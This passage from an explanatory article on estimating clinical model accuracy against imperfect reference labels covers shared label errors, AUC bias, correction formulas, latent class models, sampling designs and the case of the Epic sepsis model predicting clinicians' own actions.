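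Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) derived the bias in *Effect of dependent errors* and showed that errors which tend to coincide can make a test look either better or worse than it is. Some statisticians had assumed they always make it look better. If test and reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and their errors have a moderate positive dependence, measured sensitivity is too low at low prevalence and too high at high prevalence, and the reverse is true of measured specificity. The formula above puts the switch for measured sensitivity at a prevalence of one third when the dependence is half its maximum. When the dependence is more than three-quarters of its maximum, both measures are too high at every prevalence.

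This explains why simulations of shared errors can look more alarming than Walter and colleagues' result. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, took a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity and scored it against imperfect references across almost the whole range of prevalence. With a reference that was 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and a prevalence of 10%, the results were:

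| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True performance | 80% | 80% |
| Measured, independent errors | 50% | 79% |
| Measured, shared errors | 94% | 89% |

In Foody's extreme case of shared errors, the classifier is wrong for every patient whose reference label is wrong. Every measure he calculated was then too high at every prevalence.

He also tested a classifier no better than a coin toss at finding the condition against a reference that was 70% sensitive and 70% specific. The classifier again made every error the reference made. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary score that is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one, rose as high as 0.65. At 50% prevalence, its measured sensitivity and specificity would both be 80%.

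Chavoshi and colleagues considered a model with 95% sensitivity and specificity at 10% prevalence, and calculated how it would measure if its errors overlapped with the label's errors as much or as little as possible. The range of measured sensitivity was widest, from 63% to 100%, when the label had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When the label's specificity was 94% or lower, measured sensitivity fell below the true 95% even with the most overlap possible, because the label had more false positives than the model.

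### Why a trained model tends to share its label's errors

Unlike a laboratory test, a machine learning model usually learns from the same reference standard later used to score it, because its training and test labels come from the same records. If a hospital's coders often enter an old stroke as a new one, the model learns to give high scores to patients with a history of stroke, and its false alarms on these patients count as correct in the test. It can also learn to give low scores to patients like the dizzy woman, whom doctors tend to send home without a scan.

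A model can learn only errors that its inputs predict, so it cannot copy random typing mistakes. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) supports this with experiments on models that outline structures in heart ultrasound images. Random errors in the training labels, such as incomplete or distorted outlines, reduced accuracy only gradually. Systematic errors reduced it more, evidently because the models learned to copy them. Shifted boundaries and merged structures reduced it most.

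The errors in that experiment lowered the score, but the score can stay high when the test labels contain the same errors. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) put identical errors into training and validation labels, and its models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong.

Patients who are hard to diagnose are a second source of shared errors, even when the model and the label have nothing else in common. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 skin images that every model in a set misclassified. If errors fell on images at random, there would have been between 0 and 3. The models' shared training data and designs could account for part of this, but the paper points to ambiguity in the images. If so, a dermatologist who labels the images will also tend to err on them. Similarly, Subtil and colleagues explain that two ordinary tests often miss the same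 mild cases because they are harder to detect by any method.

Errors in the model and the label can also be negatively correlated. If the two detect different subgroups of patients, each finds cases that the other misses, and measured sensitivity is lower than it would be if their errors were independent. This might happen when a model reads electrocardiograms and its label comes from blood tests.

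A model trained on the same kind of label is likely to share the labels' errors, but a developer should check whether it does. On the knee X-rays that the new panel disputed, Baltay and colleagues found no tendency for their classifier to agree with the repository's labels, although it had learned from labels of that kind. This is weak evidence, because the team had chosen the images to balance the classifier's errors. For a more direct check, the developer can take the patients who don't have the condition according to a better reference standard, and compare how often the model flags those wrongly labeled positive with how often it flags the rest. If the errors are independent, the model in the example should flag 10% of both groups.

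### The effect on AUC

Label errors also lower the measured AUC, and the formula is simpler. Measuring the AUC against a label means comparing a random patient with a positive label to a random patient with a negative one. The example has three kinds of pair.

- In 62.5% of pairs (0.64 × 0.977), the labels are right about both patients. The model ranks the pair correctly with a probability equal to its true AUC, say 0.90.
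- In 36.6% of pairs, both patients have the condition or neither does. The model's ranking is then a coin toss, 0.5.
- In 0.8% of pairs, the labels are the wrong way round, and the model agrees with them only 10% of the time.

The measured AUC is 0.625 × 0.90 + 0.366 × 0.5 + 0.008 × 0.10 = 0.75. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the general rule, which in the terms used here is

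apparent AUC − 0.5 = (label PPV + label NPV − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5).

The factor in the example is 0.64 + 0.977 − 1 = 0.617, so even a model that ranked every patient correctly would have a measured AUC of 0.81. At 2% prevalence the factor falls to 0.24, and a true AUC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.60. The same factor multiplies the distance between 50% and the average of sensitivity and specificity. The example model's true average is 90%, and its measured average is (61.2 + 88.2) / 2 = 74.7%.

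*A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021) gives the factor as the share of real cases among patients with a positive label minus the share among patients with a negative label, here 64% − 2.3%. The paper's upper limit on how far a model trained on noisy labels can fall short of the best possible ranking also depends on this factor. By that limit, training on the example label would take about 2.6 times as many patients as training on a perfect label for the same guarantee, and about 17 times as many at 2% prevalence.

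The factor is the same for every model tested on the same patients, so the model with the best AUC against the label also has the best true AUC, apart from chance. Overall accuracy against the label, however, can rank models in the wrong order. If the example model's sensitivity rose to 92%, its true accuracy would be 90.2%, slightly better than the 90% of a model that flags nobody. Against the label, its accuracy would be 84.9%, lower than the other model's 87.5%.

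The guarantee for AUC depends on independent errors. If one model has learned more of the label's mistakes than another, it can score higher even though it is worse. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found this pattern in ten standard machine learning datasets after people had corrected many of the wrong test labels. On the mislabelled items, larger models agreed with the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and with the corrected labels less often. With only slightly more label errors, the worse model would have had the higher accuracy on the original labels.

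## Correct the estimates and state what remains uncertain

The previous section's formulas calculate a model's score against the label from its true performance. Developers need to do the reverse and estimate true performance from the score. What they can recover depends on what else they know, such as the label's error rates, the results of other tests or the true outcomes for a small sample of patients.

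In the running example, the hospital sees only these counts:

| | Label says condition | Label says no condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 765 | 1,035 | 1,800 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 485 | 7,715 | 8,200 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The model's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, but the table gives 61.2% and 88.2%.

### Undo known label errors

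In their 1981 paper, Staquet and colleagues gave a correction for labels with known error rates. Rearranged, it subtracts from each group the positive labels that would appear there even if nobody had the condition:

corrected sensitivity = [flagged patients with a positive label − (1 − LSp) × all flagged patients] / [all positive labels − (1 − LSp) × all patients]

The label's specificity (LSp) is 95%, so if all the patients were healthy, it would wrongly mark 5% of them, or 90 of the 1,800 flagged patients and 500 of all 10,000. Subtracting these counts gives a corrected sensitivity of (765 − 90) / (1,250 − 500) = 675 / 750 = 90%.

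This works because the label marks 80% of real cases and 5% of other patients, a difference of 75 points. The subtraction therefore leaves a number equal to 75% of the real cases in each group, which is 675 for the 900 cases that the model flags and 750 for all 1,000. The 75% cancels in the division. The same method gives specificity from the negative labels: (7,715 − 0.20 × 8,200) / (8,750 − 0.20 × 10,000) = 90%.

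The label's own sensitivity does not appear in the formula for the model's sensitivity, but its specificity matters enormously.

| Assumed label specificity | Corrected sensitivity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 234% | 3.6% |
| 94% | 101% | 8.8% |
| 95% (correct) | 90% | 10.0% |
| 96% | 82% | 11.2% |
| 97% | 75% | 12.3% |
| 100% | 61% | 15.6% |

An error of two percentage points in the label's specificity moves the corrected estimate by 15 points. The estimate of the model's specificity changes much less. If the hospital assumed a label sensitivity of 70% instead of 80%, it would estimate the model's specificity at 91.4%, and if it assumed 90%, it would estimate 89.0%.

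Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared the Staquet correction formula with one from a 1996 paper by Brenner. They simulated studies of 50 to 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 30%, with a reference standard that was better than, worse than or equal to the new test. When the errors were independent, the Staquet formula was accurate, although it needed more than 200 patients if the new test was better than the reference. The Brenner formula did worse than no correction.

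*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (2022), which rederives the Staquet formula, offers a simple explanation for that odd result. It argues that Brenner's equations predict the apparent values from the true ones and that the 2021 comparison probably misread them. The algebra supports this, since the equations match the forward formulas in the previous section. Using them as a correction applies the label's errors a second time, which in the running example would lower the sensitivity from 61% to 46%.

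The Staquet formula can give impossible values when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found this in real data on tooth decay. Examiners had marked 92% of the teeth as having early decay, although their published sensitivity was 79.6%. The formula therefore put the prevalence at 120% and lowered the estimate of a laser device's specificity from 81% to 4%. In another dataset, on cell samples from HIV patients, prevalence was moderate and the formula raised the estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%.

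Both formulas failed in the simulations when the test and the reference made related errors. In the running example, if shared errors add 30 patients to the 765 whom the model flags and the label marks, measured sensitivity rises from 61.2% to 63.6%, but corrected sensitivity rises from 90% to 94%. With 75 extra patients, corrected sensitivity reaches 100%. A model trained on the same kind of label is likely to share the label's errors, so the correction will tend to overstate the model's performance. An impossible result means that an assumption is wrong or the sample is too small, but the assumptions can be wrong even when the result is plausible.

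### Estimate error rates from several imperfect tests

If the label's error rates are unknown, a latent class model, like the one in the campylobacter study, can estimate them from several imperfect tests. The simplest version has four steps.

1. Give the same patients at least three tests, and count how many patients have each pattern of results. Three yes/no tests have eight possible patterns.
2. Write the expected share of each pattern in terms of the unknown prevalence and error rates. If errors are independent, the share with three positive results is p × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃).
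3. Let a computer search for the prevalence and error rates whose expected counts best match the real ones.
4. Read the model's sensitivity and specificity from the solution.

Suppose the hospital adds a blood test with 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity. About 505 of the 10,000 patients should then have three positive results, 504 from the first part of the formula and 1 from the second.

Estimating the prevalence and two error rates for each test requires at least three tests. With three tests there are seven unknowns, and the data supply seven independent numbers because the shares of the eight result patterns add up to 100%. Two tests would supply only three numbers for five unknowns. Four tests would supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the six extra numbers would allow a check on the assumption of independence.

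Even then, each solution has a counterpart that fits the data equally well. For example, the data would look the same if 10% of patients had the condition and the model had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, or if 90% had it and the model had a sensitivity and specificity of 10%. Researchers choose between the two by assuming that the tests do better than chance. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated judgments by a language model, shows that if the labeller actually does worse than chance, the estimated prevalence approaches 100% minus the true one. If it does exactly as well as chance, the data cannot determine the prevalence.

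The assumption about whether tests err independently matters just as much. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 patients for each of several situations. Every patient had four similar blood tests and one laboratory culture that erred independently of them. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients but the analysis assumed independence, the 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of the datasets. Allowing the blood tests' errors to be dependent among infected patients raised this to 97%. When the analysis treated the culture as perfect, the intervals for the blood tests' specificity never contained the true value.

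Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when it may be absent, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. However, they discarded 3–13% of the most general version's runs because the computation had not settled on a reliable answer.

They also reanalysed data on 320 patients with fever in Thailand, some of whom had melioidosis, a bacterial infection. All five tests were positive in 69 patients. The model that assumed independent errors predicted only 49, and the one that allowed for dependence between tests in both infected and uninfected patients predicted 65. The estimated sensitivity of culture ranged from 60% to 74% across the models. According to Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, models with different assumptions about dependence can all fit well and still give different estimates, so good fit does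 not show which estimate is right. A developer should therefore fit several models and report the range of estimates.

Latent class models have a further problem when the labels come from medical records. The model estimates whatever the tests have in common, and the researcher interprets that as the disease. If the tests are a billing code, a discharge letter and a language model's reading of that letter, all three will be negative for a dizzy woman sent home without a scan, even if she has the disease, because they all depend on what the doctor wrote.

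### Do not recheck only the disagreements

If a hospital can afford definitive scans for only some patients and uses them only where the model and the label disagree, it will miss every error that the model and the label share. Statisticians call this approach discrepant analysis.

In the running example with independent errors, the hospital would scan 1,520 patients. It would find 180 real cases among the 1,035 whom only the model marked and 80 among the 485 whom only the label marked. It would also count as cases the 765 patients whom both marked, although 45 of them are healthy. The estimated sensitivity would be (765 + 180) / (765 + 180 + 80) = 92.2%, close to the true 90%. But if the errors overlapped as much as possible, the same procedure would give the same model a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 94.8%.

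Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, explain that rechecking disagreements always raises the measured sensitivity and specificity. Sometimes this brings the estimates closer to the true values, as in the first case above, but nobody can tell whether it has from the rechecked patients alone. The 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reports that methodologists typically advise against the practice.

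### Check a random sample from every group

Hawkins and colleagues' remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements as well. The hospital divides its patients into the four groups of the first table, scans some from each, and multiplies the share of cases found by the size of the group. This requires no assumption about how the errors relate to each other. With 200 scans per group, a typical result would be:

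| Group | Patients | Cases among 200 scanned | Estimated cases in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, positive label | 765 | 188 | 719 |
| Flagged, negative label | 1,035 | 35 | 181 |
| Not flagged, positive label | 485 | 33 | 80 |
| Not flagged, negative label | 7,715 | 1 | 39 |

The estimated sensitivity is (719 + 181) / (719 + 181 + 80 + 39) = 88%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the last row, where each case found represents 39 patients. If none of the 200 scans in that row had shown a case, the estimate would have been 92%, and with two cases it would have been 85%. The overall margin of error is about ±5.5 percentage points.

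The hospital could narrow the margin to about ±4 points with the same 800 scans by assigning roughly 495 to the last group, 225 to the third, 55 to the second and 25 to the first. A plain random sample would need about 2,200 scans to match that. Grouping has a similar benefit in Hawkins and colleagues' invented example, where the condition is much more common. There, 800 checks gave a sensitivity of 95.6% ± 1.4 points, which would have taken about 1,450 checks without the grouping.

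In a simple random sample, the precision of the sensitivity estimate depends on the number of real cases. At 10% prevalence, a sample of 400 scans contains about 40 cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 9.5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many scans.

A plain sample of 1,000 would also let the hospital estimate the label's sensitivity, at 80% ± 8 points, and its specificity, at 95% ± 1.5 points. Counting how many of the sample's 100 real cases the model flagged gives a model sensitivity of 90% ± 6 points, without assuming that the model's errors are independent of the label's. The hospital should not calculate the model's sensitivity by putting the label estimates into the Staquet formula, because small changes in the label's specificity change the result too much. A label specificity of 93.5% gives a model sensitivity of 108%, which is impossible, and 96.5%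 gives 78%.

The large set of surrogate labels can still sharpen some estimates. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, review a family of methods that includes "prediction-powered inference" and "design-based supervised learning". For an average such as the prevalence, the idea is:

estimate = average label among all patients + average of (truth − label) in the checked sample.

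The label marks 12.5% of all 10,000 patients. Among the 1,000 checked patients, it wrongly marks 45 and misses 20, so it is 2.5 points too high and the corrected estimate is 10%. The margin of error is about ±1.6 points, compared with ±1.9 from the checked sample alone. Using the labels narrows the margin about as much as scanning 400 more patients would, and a more accurate label would narrow it further. The method is valid however inaccurate the label is, provided the researchers choose the checked patients at random with known probabilities.

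### Correct for patients who never had the definitive test

Hospitals often already have definitive results, but only for patients whom doctors decided to test. Suppose that doctors scan 80% of the patients whom the model flags and 10% of the others, and that the scan is always right. The scanned patients include 720 cases and 720 healthy patients whom the model flagged, and 10 cases and 810 healthy patients whom it did not. A study that used only scanned patients would report a sensitivity of 720 / 730 = 98.6% and a specificity of 810 / 1,530 = 53%.

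The usual correction is to weight each scanned patient by the inverse of their probability of being scanned. The 720 flagged cases then count as 720 / 0.8 = 900 and the 10 unflagged cases as 10 / 0.1 = 100, which recovers the true sensitivity of 90%. The same weights recover the specificity.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same model result, doctors are no more likely to scan those with the condition. Doctors tend to violate this assumption because they scan the patients who look ill. If they scanned 20 of the 100 unflagged patients with the condition, while still scanning 10% of unflagged patients overall, the weighted estimate would be 900 / 1,100 = 82%. The 2019 review lists 48 statistical methods for this situation, which differ mainly in whether they make this assumption or a different one about how doctors choose whom to scan.

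Some studies give a cheaper test to the patients who missed the definitive one, which adds a second imperfect reference standard that needs its own correction. Others give tests in sequence, with each result determining whether the patient gets the next. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, warn that estimates from such a sequence are generally biased if the analysis ignores how patients reached each test. The size of the bias depends on the prevalence and on how closely the tests' errors are related. The most direct solution is for the hospital to scan a few randomly chosen patients whom doctors would not have scanned, if that is safe and the patients agree.

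### Use past gaps or several AI-made labels

Some projects cannot check the true outcome for any current patients but have done so for earlier ones. In *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026) use past gaps between the proxy and the true outcome to adjust new estimates. They developed the method for Meta, where quick measurements stand in for slow ones, but it also applies to a hospital that audits its codes each year.

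Suppose codes overstated prevalence by 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 percentage points in five past audits. The average gap is 2.5 points, so a new code-based figure of 12.5% becomes 10%. The gaps have a variance of 1. If 0.25 of that is sampling error in the audits, the remaining 0.75 is real variation from year to year. Adding this 0.75 to the new figure's sampling variance widens the margin of error from ±0.65 to about ±1.8 points.

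This assumes that the new gap comes from the same distribution as the old ones, which would not be true if the coding rules changed. Five audits are also too few to estimate the variation well. For such cases, the method has a version that resamples the past audits and widens the interval further.

Correction does not always improve an estimate. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, prove that applying prediction-powered inference to an already adequate proxy increases the average squared error, because the checked sample adds noise. Their software therefore first tests whether the checked sample represents the population, whether proxy and outcome agree for individuals and on average, and whether their relationship holds across settings. It can then reweight an unrepresentative sample or rescale badly calibrated scores, but no later adjustment can repair a proxy that ranks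 people poorly. In two of the six uses at Meta that they describe, every candidate proxy failed.

Egami and Shin cover data that three or more AI systems have labelled and nobody has checked. They extend the latent class approach by assuming that the systems' errors are independent of one another among items with the same true status and the same observed features, such as the length or difficulty of a text. This assumption can still hold if two language models both do badly on long reports, as long as the analysis takes length into account.

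Their method first estimates each labeller's error rates and then rescales its labels. With the running example's error rates, a positive label becomes (1 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 1.27 and a negative one becomes (0 − 0.05) / 0.75 = −0.07. The rescaled labels average 1 among real cases and 0 among other patients. The method then multiplies them in pairs and triples and combines the products so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates largely cancel.

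Egami and Shin tested this on 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials, asking how an accusation of wrongdoing affected whether officials passed a complaint upwards. Expert labels gave an effect of −1.04. Three language models' labels, each treated as true, gave effects from −1.87 to −0.39, and combining the three gave −0.84. Over 500 resamples, the combined method's 95% intervals contained the expert estimate 86% of the time, compared with 15–57% for the single models and 98% for a method that used 500 expert labels. The combined method's intervals were too narrow, probably because the models shared errors that the observed features did not explain.

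Adding labellers and taking a majority vote does not solve the problem. In a simulation based on political advertisements, intervals based on the vote of 15 labellers contained the true value only 54% of the time. With four or more labellers, a developer can check whether different sets of three give the same answer. The assumption fails if they disagree, but agreement does not prove that it holds. Egami and Shin advise choosing labellers from different model families, and collecting expert labels when independence is in serious doubt.

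### Train with a corrected loss

A developer can also correct known label errors during training, by replacing the usual penalty, or loss, with a mixture of the penalties for both possible labels. Write L₁ for the ordinary penalty if the patient has the condition and L₀ for the penalty if not. For a label that misses 20% of cases and wrongly marks 5% of other patients, the corrected penalties are:

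- positive label: (0.95 × L₁ − 0.20 × L₀) / 0.75
- negative label: (0.80 × L₀ − 0.05 × L₁) / 0.75

A patient with the condition has an 80% chance of a positive label and a 20% chance of a negative one. Averaging over those chances cancels the L₀ terms and leaves L₁, the penalty that a perfect label would have given. For healthy patients, the average also equals the penalty from a perfect label.

The correction works on average, not for each person. The dizzy woman's label is still 0, and the model's loss for giving her a score of 0.8 rises slightly, from 1.61 to 1.70. The correction helps by giving more weight to similar patients whose strokes doctors recorded. If doctors miss every stroke in patients like her, it cannot help.

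If the label's error rates are the same for all patients, a simpler route is to train on the label as usual and then convert each score with (score − 0.05) / 0.75. A learned risk of 12.5% becomes a true risk of 10%.

Treatment can change a surrogate label's error rates. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-examined medical cost as a stand-in for medical need, the label used in the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Among patients outside the programme, cost wrongly indicated high need in 37% of those without high need and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, cost wrongly indicated high need in 64% and missed it in 13%, which fits the idea that closer supervision finds more illness and costs more money.

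Their method therefore trains a separate model for each treatment to predict the true outcome under that treatment, using that treatment's error rates in the corrected loss. It gives more weight to patients who were unlikely to get the treatment they got, so that each treatment group resembles the whole population. The method assumes that error rates are the same for all patients with the same treatment and true outcome, that the data include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment. The hospital that sent every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care would violate the last assumption.

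When the label's error rates are unknown, the method can estimate them from two outside facts. If one kind of patient certainly does not have the condition, the learned risk for that patient is the label's false positive rate, which is 5% in the running example. If another kind certainly has it, the learned risk is the label's sensitivity, which is 80%. The known prevalence can replace either fact. For example, if the average learned risk is 12.5%, the prevalence is 10% and the false positive rate is 5%, then the label misses 20% of cases.

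Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 60,000 records and five combinations of label error. A model trained on the true outcomes was right about 77% of the time. With known error rates, their method reached 73–75%. A model that allowed for treatment but ignored label errors ranged from 51% to 75%, and did best when the label made both kinds of error equally often, because equal error rates do not move the 50% cut-off. When their method had to estimate the error rates, its accuracy fell to 65–69%, below the best result of the model that ignored label errors.

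### Report a range when the error rates are unknown

A developer with no checked sample and only a rough idea of the label's errors can still work out which values the data allow. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that without outside information, labels whose errors may be related in any way give no information about prevalence, however many labels there are, because the data would look the same if all of them were unrelated to the truth.

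Minimum values for the label's sensitivity and specificity are enough to give a range for the outcome's prevalence. If the label marks a share w of patients and its sensitivity and specificity are at least a and b, the prevalence lies between (w + b − 1) / b and w / a. In the running example, w = 12.5%, a = 80% and b = 95%, so the range is 7.9% to 15.6%.

Similar reasoning gives ranges for the model's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the hospital knows the label's error rates exactly but not how its errors relate to the model's. Of the 1,000 real cases, 800 have a positive label, as do 450 healthy patients. The model flags 765 of these 1,250 patients. At most 450 of those flagged are healthy, so between 315 and 765 are real cases. The model may also flag any number of the 200 cases that the label missed. Its sensitivity is therefore between 31.5% and 96.5%, and its specificity between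 83.5% and 90.7%.

Sensitivity is at the lower end of its range if the model has reproduced every false positive in the label, so this end matters particularly when the training labels came from the same source. If the hospital scans 200 of the 485 patients whom only the label marked and finds 33 cases, the range narrows to roughly 70–95%. If it also scans 200 of the 1,035 whom only the model marked and finds 35, the range narrows to about 84–96%.

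If the error rates are uncertain, the developer repeats the calculation across the plausible values, some of which the data rule out. If the label's errors are independent of the model's, the label wrongly marks the same share of healthy patients whether or not the model flags them. Only 485 of the 8,200 unflagged patients (about 6%) have a positive label, so the label's specificity cannot be much below 94%. Sampling error widens any range at both ends and needs its own interval.

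Without any scans, the example hospital could honestly report: "The model's sensitivity against the label was 61%. If the label's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is between 95% and 98%, the model's true sensitivity is 69–90% if the model and the label err independently, and could be from 32% to 97% if they do not."

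## Check whether the model predicts clinicians' actions or the label's own definition

A model can predict a label accurately without helping anyone find the disease, because its inputs may already include the criteria that define the label or the doctors' response to the illness. Researchers have studied this closely in sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, so hospitals want software that warns doctors before the signs are obvious.

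*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) explains that no validated test can settle whether a patient has sepsis, partly because scientists don't fully understand its biology. Researchers who need labels for thousands of patients therefore compute them with a rule. A common choice is Sepsis-3, which an international group of specialists published in 2016. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used a version with two conditions in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

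- Doctors suspected an infection. They ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order.
- The patient's organs got worse. The SOFA score, which grades six organ systems using measurements such as bilirubin for the liver and creatinine for the kidneys, rose by at least 2 points between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection.

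The first condition describes what the doctors did, and the second describes the patient. Under this rule, a patient whom nobody treats for an infection is not labeled as having sepsis, however ill they are.

### Inputs that contain the label's definition

If a rule computes the label from bilirubin, and bilirubin is also one of the model's inputs, the model only has to learn the rule. Testing on held-out patients will not reveal the problem, because the same rule labels them. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) call such inputs "defining features" in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* and give a procedure for finding them. The procedure uses a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per input, so a researcher can plot each input's contribution.

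1. Take the inputs that correlate most strongly with the label, fit a model to each combination of them, and look for the simplest combination that reproduces the label almost perfectly.
2. Add the other inputs to that model. If their curves go flat, the inputs from step 1 define the label.

The second step distinguishes an input that defines the label from one that only predicts it well, because only a defining input leaves nothing for the other inputs to explain.

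The researchers tried this on about 404,000 measurement points from 620 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany. In the table, "fit" is the share of variation in the label that the model explains.

| Label | Defining inputs found | Fit without them | Fit with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver part of the SOFA score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney part of the SOFA score | Creatinine and 24-hour urine output | 25% | 95% |
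| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

The curve for bilirubin had steps at the thresholds in the liver rule. For Sepsis-3, the curve for the SOFA score went flat, even though the score is half of the definition, because almost everyone in this unit had failing organs. Of 28,122 records with a suspected infection, only 522 had a SOFA score below 2, so a suspected infection meant a 98% chance of a sepsis label. The label for these patients therefore depended almost entirely on whether doctors suspected an infection. The SOFA score would matter more on an ordinary ward, where fewer patients have failing organs.

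The procedure also works on a finished model when its training data isn't available, by treating the model's answers as the labels. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network with 43 inputs to predict the liver score, and it was correct on 97% of the test data. Bilirubin alone explained 99% of the variation in its answers. When they replaced every bilirubin value with the average, the network predicted 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76%, about what it would get by always answering 0. A second network, trained without bilirubin, also reached only 76%. The first network would therefore be useless for a patient without a bilirubin measurement.

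These experiments predicted the label from measurements taken at the same time, whereas many sepsis models try to predict it hours ahead. Forecasting is harder and more useful, since the inputs contain today's creatinine and the label depends on tomorrow's. Hagmann and colleagues expect the problem to persist in forecasting, because the measurements change slowly and datasets often fill gaps by repeating the last value, but they did not test this. A developer can test it by applying the sepsis rule to the patient's current values and using the result as a baseline forecast that the model has to beat.

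One remedy is to label patients without using the model's inputs. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019) had clinicians mark which patients had sepsis, so the label did not depend directly on any published rule. But if the clinicians who mark the patients also order their tests, the orders may still reveal the label. Hagmann and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast the measurements used in the label's definition, then applying the definition to the forecasts.

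### Inputs that record a clinician's suspicion

Antibiotic prescriptions predict sepsis well because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect it. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, used these prescriptions as an input to its sepsis model. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, gives this as an example of an input that stands in for the outcome. Another of its examples is a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.

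Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model's training label had the same weakness as its inputs. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who tested the model, said that Epic had in essence trained it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

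Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but a Michigan team measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalizations in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At an alert threshold of 6 on its 100-point scale, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an early warning is meant to help.

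The fall from 0.83 to 0.63 has more than one cause, because the Michigan team used a different hospital as well as a different label. The team's label combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, kept the hospital, the model and the label the same and changed only which of the model's scores they counted. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model updates its score every 20 minutes, and the researchers used each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time.

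| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were the first orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. For scores from before any of these orders, the PPV was about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert gave almost no information.

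An AUC below 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the model ranks patients backwards. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without it stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours, and a longer stay gives a score more chances to reach a high value. The model also has less information early in a stay. To estimate the size of these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two cut-offs. So perhaps 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop in AUC came from the earlier cut-off, and the remaining 0.06 or so may reflect its reliance on what doctors had ordered. Neither model could detect sepsis at this hospital before the doctors had started to respond to it.

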